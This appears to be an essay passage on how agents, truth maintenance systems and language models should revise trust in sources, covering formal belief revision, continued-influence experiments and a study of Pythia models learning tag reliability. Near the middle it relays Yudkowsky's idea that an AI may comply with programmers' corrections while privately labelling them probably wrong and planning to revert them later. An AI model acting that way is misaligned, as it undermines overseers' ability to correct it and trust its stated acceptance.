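An agent that keeps a set of sentences it will believe from each source still has to accept or reject each sentence whole. Suppose a patient draws up such a set for her doctor. She doesn't want to believe the doctor about the weather, so she leaves out "it will stay dry". The set must include whatever any sentence in it entails, so she also has to leave out "you are ill and it will stay dry". If the doctor says this longer sentence, she ignores the diagnosis too.

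*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level of credibility. When an agent hears a sentence at this level, it stops believing the opposite but doesn't start believing the sentence. With such a level, the King of Siam could have responded to the report of frozen lakes by giving up his belief that lakes never freeze and waiting for a second traveller. But the middle level also applies to whole sentences, so a patient who put the doctor's sentence there would stop believing that it was false but still not believe that she was ill.

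### Widening a report

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, proposed that the hearer should weaken a statement before believing it, so that it distinguishes only between possibilities she trusts the speaker to tell apart. In his example, a doctor gives a patient a diagnosis and adds that the jewel in her necklace is not a diamond. If she trusts the doctor about illness but not about jewels, she accepts the diagnosis and leaves her beliefs about the jewel unchanged.

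The hearer first divides the states into groups, called cells, so that each state belongs to exactly one. Mathematicians call such a division a partition. Two states share a cell if she doesn't trust the speaker to tell them apart. The patient trusts the doctor to tell illness from health but not rain from dry weather, so the doctor's partition has two cells:

- ill, rain; ill, dry
- well, rain; well, dry

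When the doctor says something, the agent finds the states in which it is true and adds every other state from the same cells. She then revises her beliefs by keeping the most plausible of all these states.

| The doctor says | It is true in | After widening | The patient then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are ill | ill, rain; ill, dry | ill, rain; ill, dry | She is ill and it will rain |
| It will stay dry | ill, dry; well, dry | all four states | She is well and it will rain |
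| You are ill and it will stay dry | ill, dry | ill, rain; ill, dry | She is ill and it will rain |

In the last row, she takes "ill and dry" to mean only "ill". She keeps her belief about the rain because she already held it, not because of anything the doctor said. If she had started with no opinion about the weather, she would still have none.

Hunter originally gave the same rank to every state that the patient disbelieved. With that ranking, "ill, rain" and "ill, dry" would tie once the doctor had spoken, and the patient would stop believing it was raining merely because she had learned that she was ill. *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) avoids this by using a three-level ranking like the one above.

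AGM revision is the special case in which every state has a cell to itself. The hearer then trusts the speaker to tell any two states apart, so widening his statement adds nothing and she believes whatever he says. At the other extreme, all the states share one cell and nothing he says changes her beliefs, even if it is compatible with all of them. Booth and Hunter defend this by asking why a hearer should accept information from an untrusted source just because it is consistent with what she already thinks. A defender of default trust would answer that she has no reason to doubt it.

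### Two batteries

It would be simpler for the hearer to list the subjects on which she trusts each speaker and discard the rest of what he says. That would be enough for the doctor, but some speakers can judge a combination of facts without being able to judge each one. Booth and Hunter illustrate this with a lamp that takes two batteries. It shines brightly if both work, dimly if only one works and not at all if neither does.

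Suppose a woman and her rival each supply one of a lamp's two batteries. She believes that hers works and has no opinion about his. He tries the lamp in private and tells her about the batteries. She trusts him to distinguish a bright light, a dim light and no light, so his partition has three cells: both batteries work, exactly one works, and neither works.

If he says "My battery is dead", she believes him. His statement is true if only her battery works or if neither does, and widening adds the state in which only his works. She finds the first of these three states the most plausible because she already believes that her battery is good.

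But if he says "My battery works", she learns nothing about his battery. He might have seen a dim light and assumed his battery powered it when hers did. Widening accounts for this by adding the state in which only her battery works.

If he says "Both batteries work", she believes this too, because the cell it picks out contains only one state. A rival who wants her to think well of his battery will therefore do better by making this stronger claim. Booth and Hunter call their rule manipulable for this reason, but they consider this neither surprising nor undesirable. In their view, someone who trusts a speaker to draw a distinction also accepts what follows from it. That answer is fair as long as the rival reports the light honestly, but she has no protection if he saw a dim light and says that both batteries work.

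Booth and Hunter also proved which general conditions a rule must satisfy to be equivalent to widening by cells followed by AGM revision. With any such widening, a hearer who fully accepts a sentence from a speaker would also fully accept its negation from that speaker, because both depend on whether the partition separates the states where the sentence is true from those where it is false. This suits a doctor with a good test for an infection, but not a traveller in Australia, who can vouch that there are black swans if he has seen one but can't vouch that there are none just because he hasn't.

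Partitions also take a lot of memory to store. Two yes-or-no facts give four states, but twenty give more than a million, and a program that stored the cells state by state would need an entry for every state for each speaker.

### When trusted sources disagree

If two speakers contradict each other on a matter the hearer trusts both to judge, no state fits both reports, and widening alone does not resolve the conflict. Hunter therefore replaced the partition with distances between states, which can differ for each speaker. A greater distance between two states means the hearer trusts that speaker more to tell them apart.

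His example compares a general practitioner with a specialist. Any doctor can diagnose an ear infection, but diagnosing skin cancer usually takes a specialist. For the specialist, the distance between any two different states is 2. For the general practitioner, it is 2 if the states differ over the ear infection and 1 if they differ only over the cancer.

The hearer starts with a threshold of 0 and assumes that a speaker cannot tell two states apart if the distance between them is at most the threshold. If no state then fits all the widened reports, she raises the threshold by 1 and tries again.

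Suppose the general practitioner tells a patient, "You have an ear infection but not skin cancer", and the specialist tells her, "You have skin cancer". At a threshold of 0, the two reports conflict. At a threshold of 1, the patient keeps only "You have an ear infection" from the general practitioner's report and accepts the specialist's report unchanged. She ends up believing that she has both conditions, each on the word of the doctor best placed to judge it.

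Unlike the likelihood ratios in the Bayesian models, these distances don't multiply when independent witnesses agree. If twenty general practitioners said that she didn't have cancer, a threshold of 1 would exclude all twenty reports, and the specialist would still prevail. Hunter and Booth consider groups of agents that report the same information in *Joint Trust for Belief Revision*.

Hunter intended the distances to ensure that the hearer believes the most trusted reports, but they can fail because a single threshold applies to every report. Suppose the general practitioner says only that the patient has an ear infection, while the specialist says that she has skin cancer and no ear infection. The patient trusts them equally about ears, so thresholds of 0 and 1 both leave a conflict. At 2, she no longer trusts either doctor to tell any of the states apart, so she learns nothing from them.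 She loses even the cancer diagnosis, which nobody disputed and which came from the doctor she trusts most on the subject. To keep it, she would have to split the specialist's statement into two reports and raise the threshold only for the reports that conflict. Splitting alone would not help, because all the reports would still share a threshold.

Another fault in the 2014 method is that its groups can overlap, although Hunter stated that they would always form a partition. A nurse who judges fever by touch might be able to tell 37 degrees from 39, but not 38 from either. Hunter's rules allow 38 to be at distance 1 from both 37 and 39, and those two to be at distance 2 from each other. At a threshold of 1, 38 then belongs with both 37 and 39, which don't belong with each other. Booth and Hunter later proposed a stricter rule, under which the distance from 37 to 39 may not exceed the larger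 of the other two distances. This rule keeps the groups separate, but it can't represent the nurse, because a hearer who thinks that she confuses 38 with both 37 and 39 has to treat her as unable to tell 37 from 39. Booth and Hunter left the full development of their method to future work.

### Working out who is the expert

So far we have assumed that the patient knows what each doctor can judge. Usually a hearer has to find that out, for example by checking how accurate each source has been. *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2023) describes a program that adjusts its trust in this way and then uses that trust to decide what to believe.

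But judging a source's accuracy requires knowing the facts, which the agent may have to learn from the same sources. *Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) cites Yasser and Ismail (2021), who describe trust and belief as inseparable for this reason. An agent should accept reports from sources it believes trustworthy, and should trust sources whose reports turn out to be reliable. Singleton and Booth conclude that the agent should revise trust and belief together, so that a change in trust can also lead it to drop or restore something a source said earlier.

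They give each source a partition, as Hunter does, but the agent doesn't know what the partition is. It has reports about several cases, such as different patients, and some information that is certain, such as the result of a reliable test. In their hospital example, two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a condition called X:

| Source | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | has X | no test |
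| Dr A | doesn't have X | has X |
| Dr B | no report | doesn't have X |

Singleton and Booth assume that a source's statement is false only when it goes beyond the source's expertise, and that a source's expertise is the same in every case. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. The test is reliable, so patient 1 has X.
2. Dr A said that patient 1 didn't have X. An expert on X would have been right, so Dr A is not an expert on X.
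3. Dr A is therefore no expert on whether patient 2 has X either.
4. Nothing counts against Dr B, so the agent supposes that Dr B is an expert on X.
5. Dr B says that patient 2 doesn't have X, so patient 2 doesn't have it.

The agent has revised its beliefs about patient 2 because of a test on someone else, although nobody has examined her again. Before it learned of Dr A's mistake, it could conclude only that at least one of the two doctors was not an expert on X.

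Singleton and Booth count the first three steps as knowledge and the last two only as belief, because step 4 is an optimistic guess. Dr B may never have diagnosed X correctly. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an agent might start by giving Dr B an even chance of being reliable and patient 2 an even chance of having X. After Dr B reports that she doesn't have X, the agent should be only 75 per cent sure that she doesn't.

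Step 2 is also harsh because one error disqualifies Dr A, even if he was right about X in 99 patients out of 100. The three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments also treated one error as disqualifying. In Singleton and Booth's framework, an agent can believe that a source is an expert on a question, believe that he isn't, or have no view. They leave degrees of expertise to later work.

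### How much to keep from a statement that is partly wrong

Suppose a doctor says that a patient doesn't have X but does have Y, and a test then shows that she has X. The agent has to decide whether to keep believing that she has Y. The doctor may have been wrong only about X, in which case she has both conditions, or wrong about both, in which case she has only X.

Singleton and Booth offer two methods that give sources as much credit as the evidence allows, but the two disagree here. One maximises the number of separate conditions on which each source is an expert. It therefore favours the possibility that the doctor was wrong only about X, and the agent believes the patient has Y. The other maximises the number of cells each source has. Whichever state was true, the doctor confused it with the one he reported, so he can have at most three of the four cells. The two possibilities tie, and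 the agent forms no belief about Y. I see no general reason to prefer either answer, because a doctor who misses X may be careless about everything, or X may be unusually hard to detect.

A third method assumes that sources mostly talk about what they know, so it looks for the explanation in which they stray from their expertise least often. This has an awkward result. Suppose Dr A says that patient 1 has X, Dr B denies it, and there is no test. One of them has overstepped, and the agent can't tell which. Now Dr A says that patient 2 has X too. If Dr B is the expert, Dr A has overstepped twice, but if Dr A is, Dr B has overstepped only once. The agent therefore sides with Dr A about both patients, although nobody has checked anything he said.

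He could get the same result by repeating his first statement. Singleton and Booth acknowledge that under this method, repeating a report can change what the agent believes, even when the repetition adds no evidence.

None of the three methods looks easy to run on a large problem. Two conditions give four states, and there are 15 ways to divide four states into cells. Four conditions give 16 states and more than 10 billion ways to divide them, which the agent has to consider for every source. Singleton and Booth did not study how much computation their methods need.

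### Competent liars

Someone can also say something they know to be false. Singleton and Booth exclude this case by assuming that all sources are honest. Hunter also sets it aside, remarking that a hearer who suspects a speaker of dishonesty has little reason to believe any part of the message.

If Dr A recognised X in patient 1 and lied about it, an agent that followed Singleton and Booth would conclude that he couldn't diagnose X. It would ignore what he said about X even with patients he had no reason to deceive. It would still trust him about Y, where he might have the same motive to lie.

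Hunter's remark goes too far the other way. Sperber and colleagues' Joan knows a great deal about Japanese prints but is less trustworthy when she is selling one. A buyer has no reason to doubt her if she mentions the time. He should also believe her if she admits that the print she is selling is a copy, but be wary if she says it is an original. No partition allows for this, because both statements require her to tell a copy from an original, and she can do that very well.

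## What should an agent give up when a trusted source turns out to be wrong?

Anna tells a household robot that the library is open on Mondays and that the bridge is closed. The robot knows that the number 12 bus takes the long way round whenever the bridge is closed, so it concludes that the bus will take the long way. Ben, who has never met Anna, also tells the robot that the bus will take the long way. On Monday the robot goes to the library and finds a notice that the library never opens on Mondays.

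The robot has to stop believing what Anna said about the library and decide what to believe about the bridge and the bus. It could give up only the statement about the library, give up everything Anna has told it, or trust her less and recalculate how strongly to believe each thing that depends on what she said.

Giving up only the false statement is quick, and it does no harm if Anna's mistake was a fluke. But a robot that always did this would never trust her less, no matter how many mistakes she made. Giving up everything she said is usually too drastic, because most of it is probably true.

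The robot could also give up too much or too little. If it deleted Anna's statements and everything it had inferred from them, it would lose the belief about the bus, though Ben's word still supports it. If it deleted only her statements, it would keep that belief even if Ben had never spoken. To avoid both errors, the robot has to record what supports each belief.

### Keeping a record of reasons

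A truth maintenance system is a program that keeps such records. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) traces these systems to Jon Doyle's 1978 master's thesis at MIT. Doyle designed his as a separate module that could manage the beliefs of many kinds of problem-solving program. An inference engine draws conclusions and passes each one, with the reasons for it, to the truth maintenance system, which keeps track of which conclusions still have support. The same records help a program explain its answers, which users usually want, as Temple University's *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* points out with the example of a stockbroker asking for advice.

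The robot's records might look like this:

| Belief | Reasons for it |
|---|---|
| The library is open on Mondays | Anna said so; Anna is right about the library |
| The bridge is closed | Anna said so; Anna is right about the bridge |
| The bus will take the long way | The bridge is closed; the bus takes the long way whenever it is |
| The bus will take the long way | Ben said so; Ben is right about the bus |

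When the robot sees the notice, which contradicts its belief about the library, it traces that belief back to its reasons. The robot did hear Anna say so, so the faulty reason must be the assumption that she was right about the library. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, presented this ability to pinpoint assumptions as a great improvement on traditional methods. A simpler program responds to a contradiction by undoing its most recent assumption, even if that assumption didn't contribute to the contradiction.

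Suppose the robot also withdraws the assumption that Anna is right about the bridge. The belief that the bridge is closed then loses its only support, so the robot drops it. The belief about the bus loses one set of reasons but still has the other, so the robot keeps it. If Ben later proves unreliable as well, the robot drops the belief about the bus too.

How much the robot drops depends on how its programmer wrote the assumptions. If each statement has its own assumption, the notice makes the robot drop only its belief about the library. If there is a single assumption that Anna is always right, which is Turing's premise about his teacher, the robot also drops its belief about the bridge. The truth maintenance system can calculate what follows from giving up an assumption, but someone still has to decide which one to give up.

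The system also has to guard against beliefs that support each other in a circle. Suppose the robot learns that the bus takes the long way *only* when the bridge is closed. It can now infer the closure from the bus's route, as well as the reverse. If it stopped trusting both Anna and Ben, each belief would still have the other as a reason. Doyle therefore required beliefs to be well founded, which means that a chain of reasons has to start outside the circle.

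In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer proposed storing each belief with every set of assumptions that is just enough to support it. For the belief about the bus, one set contains only the assumption that Anna is right about the bridge, and another contains only the assumption that Ben is right about the bus. Doyle's system works with one set of current assumptions and has to update its beliefs when that set changes. With de Kleer's system, the robot can look up what to believe if it trusts Anna, Ben, both or neither, which is useful while it is undecided. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every new assumption, and twenty assumptions give more than a million.

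A robot that stops believing Anna should still keep a record of what she said, in case the notice turns out to be a prank and it has to change its mind again. Singleton and Booth make it a basic requirement that the same reports lead to the same beliefs, whatever order they arrive in. A robot that erased Anna's past statements when it found a mistake would break this requirement, because it would lose what she said before the discovery but keep what she said afterwards.

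A program that stores "The bridge is closed" without recording who said so, as McCarthy's advice taker would have done, can't tell which claims to reconsider when a source turns out to be wrong. People also can't simply delete a claim that a language model picked up in training, because the model has no list of beliefs and reasons to edit.

### Recalculating trust

In a truth maintenance system of this kind, a belief is either in or out, so the robot needs probabilities to trust Anna *less*. Suppose that before the mistake it thought there was an 80 per cent chance that she was careful (right 95 per cent of the time) and a 20 per cent chance that she was careless (right half the time). On those figures, her answers to yes-or-no questions are true 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of the time. If the robot had no opinion about the bridge beforehand, it should have been 86 per cent sure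 of what she said.

Among 1,000 teachers like Anna who each make one statement, the 800 careful ones would make 40 mistakes and the 200 careless ones would make 100. Only 40 of the 140 teachers who are wrong are careful, so the chance that Anna is careful drops from 80 to 29 per cent. Although the robot has learned nothing new about the bridge, its belief in her statement about the bridge should fall to 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.5, or 63 per cent.

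Ben's statement also counts. Suppose he is right 80 per cent of the time and the bus takes the long way exactly when the bridge is closed. The robot's belief about the bus then depends on what it does about Anna:

| How the robot treats Anna's mistake | Belief that the bus will take the long way |
|---|---|
| It drops only the statement about the library | 96% |
| It trusts Anna less and recalculates | 87% |
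| It ignores everything Anna said | 80% |

The robot should consider it exactly as probable that the bridge is closed as that the bus is detoured, because in this example each is true exactly when the other is. Ben never mentioned the bridge, but what he said restores some of the confidence the robot lost because of Anna's mistake.

A single error lowers the robot's trust in a teacher much less if she has a good record. If the robot had first checked ten of Anna's statements and found them all true, it would have been almost certain that she was careful. Her mistake about the library would then lower its belief in her next unchecked statement only from 95.0 to 94.8 per cent. Without that record, it takes four correct statements after the mistake to bring the chance that she is careful back above 80 per cent, because in this model a mistake divides the odds that she is careful by 10, while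 a true statement multiplies them by only 1.9.

The calculation assumes that a careless teacher is equally careless about everything. If the robot keeps a separate record for each subject, it can trust her about bridges as much as it did before her mistake about the library. Whether one mistake should make the robot doubt other things she taught it depends on what caused the mistake.

### Mistakes and lies

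Yudkowsky thought that how an AI should react to its programmers' errors depends heavily on what caused them. Even many honest mistakes should lead only to an "embarrassing downgrade" of the programmers' credibility. If a programmer is wrong about one thing, the AI need not expect her to be wrong about another unless the two mistakes would have a common cause. If her thinking about some question is largely independent of her thinking about how to find errors, the AI can check her answer with the error-finding methods she taught it.

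A lie is more dangerous than an honest mistake, because the liar has a reason to hide it. An AI that knows how people behave will suspect further lies in the methods it would use to detect the first one, in its own source code, and above all in the assurance that its programmers are trustworthy.

An example with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that a claim is true and teach it a method for finding errors. If they are honest, there is a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false and, independently, a 5 per cent chance that the method is faulty. If they are dishonest, both chances are 90 per cent. The AI initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they are dishonest.

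| What the AI learns | Chance that the method is faulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% |
| The claim is false | 18% |
| The claim is false because of an honest mistake | 5% |
| The claim is false because the programmers lied | 90% |

An AI that finds a false statement often does not know why it is false. As the second row shows, it should then trust the method somewhat less, because it can't rule out a lie.

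How many of a source's other claims are in doubt depends more on what caused the error than on whether the source meant to deceive. Programmers who sincerely believe an out-of-date textbook will pass on many of its mistakes, and they may also teach methods of checking that come from the same book. A programmer who lies to keep a colleague's birthday party secret, however, has no reason to lie about arithmetic. When a lie concerns something important, the intention to deceive is itself a cause that affects especially many other claims.

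How the AI found out also matters. If it caught the programmers by using the method they had taught it, the method worked, and people who planned to lie are unlikely to have taught it a good way to catch them. Suppose the AI would have caught the lie 90 per cent of the time with a sound method and 10 per cent of the time with a faulty one. The chance that the method is faulty then falls from 90 per cent to 50.

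In Yudkowsky's worst case, the AI catches its programmers lying about something basic to its whole goal system, then telling more lies to support the first. Nearly everything it learned from them might then become doubtful at once, the kind of event he called a philosophical crisis. The AI's next step would depend on whether it has information that did not come from the programmers, such as a design document written by outsiders who took no part in the deception. Errors in that document would be fairly independent of the programmers' lies.

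### Beliefs that no longer need the teacher

An AI has to give up less in such a crisis if it has confirmed for itself what its teachers told it. Yudkowsky expected many lessons to begin as bare assertions, roughly "this will turn out to be useful, but you are too young to understand why". As the AI gained experience, it would find its own evidence for or against them. Once that evidence was strong enough to make the programmers' word unnecessary, the assertion would be "absorbed" and become an ordinary belief. He wanted the AI eventually to understand each lesson well enough to work it out again if someone deleted it.

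Suppose the programmers' word raises the AI's belief in his example, that curiosity leads to discoveries, from 50 to 86 per cent. The AI's own discoveries then provide independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises its belief to 99 per cent. If it later finds out that the programmers' word was worthless, its belief falls only to 95 per cent. Without the discoveries, it would fall back to 50.

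This works only if the evidence is independent. If the programmers also taught the AI what counts as a discovery, or chose which of its experiments to show it, the AI's experience still depends partly on them. An AI should therefore keep the record of where a belief came from, even after it has confirmed the belief. It may also need to trace where the confirmation came from.

Yudkowsky also considered what the AI should do when it thinks the programmers are mistaken but isn't confident enough to overrule them. He thought it proper for the AI to go along with a correction while labelling it as probably wrong and noting that it can put things right later if its own view proves correct. He did not regard such a label as disobedience. In a truth maintenance system, the AI could record "The programmers say that the bridge is open", plan its route accordingly, and keep its own reasons for thinking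 the bridge closed. But the AI can put things right later only if the action is reversible, and the label would not protect it from the consequences of driving onto a missing bridge.

This is an argument about how to design a machine. Yudkowsky had not built such an AI and reported no experiment on whether one would keep honest mistakes isolated or survive the discovery of a lie.

### What people do after a correction

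Many experiments have tested how people respond when they learn that something they read was false. In the usual design, people read 10 to 15 short statements about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable materials, and a later one withdraws it. When people then answer questions about the fire, many still rely on the withdrawn cause. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It occurs even in people who demonstrably remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*.

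In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) compared correcting a false claim with discrediting its source. In their first experiment, 292 participants each read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher said a blood-pressure drug called Cendexyl also treated the symptoms of menopause. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or both. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants answered questions such as whether health insurance should pay for Cendexyl, and their answers were scored so that a higher score meant more reliance on the false claim.

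| What participants read | Average reliance on the claim (0–10) |
|---|---|
| The claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| The claim and an attack on its source | 5.17 |
| The claim and a correction | 4.62 |
| The claim, a correction and an attack on its source | 4.17 |
| No such claim | 4.11 |

The correction removed about four-fifths of the claim's effect, and the attack on the source removed about three-fifths. Only the two together reduced reliance on the claim to the level of people who had never read it. The three-fifths figure may overstate the effect of the attack alone, because every challenge also told readers to disregard the claim.

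Readers who still relied on the claim somewhat after the correction may have been rational. The researcher and the gynaecologist contradicted each other, so a reader who did not fully trust the gynaecologist had some reason to keep believing the researcher a little. People can also remember a correction without accepting it. They are making a mistake only if they rely on the claim more than their trust in the two sources justifies.

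In a second experiment, with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues tested whether distrust carried over to other statements, as it does in the calculation about Anna. The false claim came from either a person or a news outlet. Some versions mentioned a conflict of interest and others a history of false claims. Participants later rated how much they would believe new claims from the same source on a related subject.

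| Average belief in new claims (0–10) | Person | News outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had challenged the source | 5.86 | 5.89 |
| Conflict of interest | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| History of false claims | 4.10 | 4.63 |

People therefore did lower their trust in the source, and they applied that lower trust to new claims. The questions made this easy because they named the source each time. But discrediting a source does not always correct false beliefs. Ecker and colleagues cite a study by Wood and others in which attacks on people who spread vaccine misinformation left readers' false beliefs unchanged. This may be because those readers had heard the same claims from many other people, just as the robot had heard about the bus from Ben.

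Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested whether a correction works better when it explains why the claim was false. They gave 365 people the story of the warehouse fire as a series of Twitter posts. Some read no correction, some read a plain one, and others read one that explained the false claim as either a lie or an honest error. All three corrections made people refer to the false cause less often, but the study found no evidence that any of them worked better than the others. A second experiment, which added a story about a van crash, gave the same result.

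This does not count against Yudkowsky's distinction. A false claim about a fire is equally false whether its author lied or was mistaken, so the reason should matter little to a reader who accepts the correction. It should affect how much the reader trusts the author's *other* statements, which the questions about the fire did not cover. An experiment by Barnes and others, described by Ecker and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Readers believed a scientist's misleading claims less after learning that he had a conflict of interest or had once made up data, but not after learning that he was sloppy or had a degree from a university with low standards. They seem to have taken dishonesty more seriously than incompetence, though a sloppy scientist's claims also deserve less trust.

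It also matters when people learn how credible a source is. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the river. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each man was either a credible journalist or a blogger with a history of misleading reports. Half the participants learned this just before reading each man's statement. The others learned it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the events.

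Forty-five minutes later, participants rated how far they agreed with the accusation. Those who had known about the sources in advance agreed more if the accuser was credible and less if the man who withdrew the accusation was credible. Among those who found out afterwards, neither man's credibility made a detectable difference. Before they knew anything about the accuser, they had relied on his claim about as much as people who knew that he was a credible journalist. They apparently trusted him by default and didn't adjust their beliefs when they learned that he was a poor source.

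A truth maintenance system is meant to make this adjustment. It can record the accuser's name with his claim before it has any information about him, and reconsider the claim whenever it receives more. But some of the participants may simply have forgotten the late information. Hey and colleagues consider this unlikely but do not rule it out.

The result seems to conflict with that of Ecker and colleagues, whose participants also learned about the source only after reading the claim, yet relied on the claim less. But those participants read the attack on the source immediately afterward, in the same article, and it included an instruction to disregard the claim. Hey's participants first answered questions that encouraged them to build the accusation into their understanding of the event. They then read only a description of the accuser, and had to infer that they should believe his accusation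 less.

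## Do language models learn in training to believe some sources more than others?

A language model learns by predicting text. A training program gives it a passage piece by piece and compares its prediction of each piece with the actual one. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual piece slightly more probable. This procedure is the same whether or not the passage is true. If the passage is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the program makes "Rome" more probable, whether the sentence comes from a novel or an encyclopedia.

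A language model has no line like Turing's "Everything that teacher says is true", and no list of stored sentences to inspect. For a language model, "believing" a claim means answering related questions as if the claim were true. Repeating the claim isn't enough, because a model can also repeat a line from a novel. To test whether a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, one can ask how to get to the tower and see whether the model gives directions to Rome or to Paris.

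### Two invented sources

That example comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They tested whether a model that has found one source more reliable than another learns more from that source's later statements. They invented two sources so that the model would have no earlier experience of either. Each source was a tag, a random string of six characters at the start of a statement.

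They took 4,000 famous people from a database and gave them meaningless aliases such as "xyz". For each person they wrote six questions, about gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, and meant that the alias stood for that person. The training had two stages:

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
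| Stage 1: questions and answers | They fit the definition (xyz was a queen) | They contradict it (abc lived in the UK) |
| Stage 2: definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Stage 2: questions and answers | None | None |

The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model that already had general training on text. In stage 1, each tag introduced 1,000 people, and the training data included five of the six answers about each person. Definitions and answers were separate items, so the model never processed both at once. In stage 2, each tag introduced another 320 people, but the data included no answers about them, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was right. The researchers then tested the model on questions about these new people, counting an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. They ran the experiment 20 times, changing the aliases, the tags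 and the division of people each time.

After stage 1, the model did better on the sixth question when it had received a reliable definition than when it had received none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none. The model had therefore learned some of the false definitions, even though five answers contradicted each one.

After stage 2, the model answered questions more accurately about people introduced with the reliable tag. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from later statements, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. It is "meta-learning" because the model has learned how to learn, and "implicit" because the training was ordinary and not designed to produce this effect. They plot the gap between the tags but give no figure for it, and call the differences "small but significant". The model predicted definitions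 with either tag equally well, so the gap came from how much it used them to answer questions.

A hearer who kept count would have distinguished the tags much more sharply. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives an estimated reliability of 99.9 per cent for a tag with 1,000 correct definitions out of 1,000, and 0.1 per cent for a tag with none correct out of 1,000. She would have accepted nearly every new definition with the reliable tag and almost none with the unreliable one.

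### An unfamiliar tag does better

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind each alias. It was right less often than on the other questions, but the gap between the two tags was larger. On this test, the model did better with definitions that carried a third tag, which first appeared in stage 2, than with those that carried the reliable tag.

Someone who judged sources by counting how often they had been right would give an unknown source a 50 per cent chance of being right, well below a source with a perfect record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they trained another model on all the data in a single stage, the reliable tag scored higher than the unknown one.

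The result makes it risky to conclude that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. Perhaps it initially took all definitions at face value and mainly learned to discount the unreliable ones. If so, however, a new tag should do only as well as the reliable one.

### When the effect appears

In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less dependable. When each tag introduced true definitions half the time, the model correctly treated both alike. The difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. When the reliable tag introduced true definitions 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag introduced false ones 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed the reliable tag's *false* definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.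 It had learned to rely on a source's general record even when it had better evidence about a particular definition.

The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It may have grown because larger models have learned more facts about famous people, rather than because they are better at telling sources apart. A model can't detect that "abc lived in the UK" conflicts with "abc is Socrates" unless it has learned where Socrates lived.

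Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2, and with questions about books and films. It was weak but statistically clear in a tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles, and it appeared in an image classifier too. In T5, a model with a different design, two-stage training produced the effect with the data about people but apparently not with the data about books and films.

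All of these data sets were artificial. In real training data, no tag is always right, and a website may be accurate on chemistry but not on history. In these data sets, "reliable" also meant only that a definition agreed with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could learn to favour sources that repeat a common misunderstanding, because much other text would seem to confirm them. The Dawid–Skene method makes the same mistake when several sources copy from one another.

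### Two possible explanations

Training on one item can change the model's answers about another. An item's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the model's error on that item would change if each parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Let *d* be the gradient of a definition, *q* the gradient of a question about the same person, and η the size of the step. After one step of training on the definition,

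change in error on the question ≈ −η (*d* · *q*)

The product *d* · *q* is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two parameters. If *d* is (2, 1) and *q* is (1, 2), the product is 4, so learning the definition also improves the answer. If *q* is (1, −2), the product is 0. The model learns the definition just as well, but its answer doesn't change.

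Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that stage 1 aligns the gradients of definitions and questions more for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. They measured the gradients for the new people before the model had trained on any of those people's definitions, and found that the gradients pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag. The gradients were also larger for that tag, which would strengthen the effect of each step.

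This shows how a tag could affect learning, but not why stage 1 aligns the gradients. One possible explanation is that training on small batches of text favours parameters for which different batches produce similar updates. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and it practically disappeared when a batch contained nearly all the data. But the model's accuracy on everything else fell too, so the test is inconclusive.

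The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model might store definitions with the two tags in slightly different places and learn in stage 1 to retrieve mainly from the place that gives useful answers. New definitions with the reliable tag would be stored there too, so the model would retrieve them more often. Both explanations could be true, since the first describes how training changes the model and the second describes what the model does after that change.

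Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for selective retrieval with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers the model computes while it processes a question. The probe used these numbers to predict which tag had introduced the person. With definitions in the usual order of tag, alias and name, it did no better than chance. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the method can work. The failure with the usual order suggests that the model's use of a claim does not depend on identifying the claim's source when it answers. More probably, the tag affected how the model stored the claim.

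If that is right, the model can learn more from one source than another without keeping a usable record of which source told it what, unlike a program that stores *Teacher says* lines.

### Web addresses

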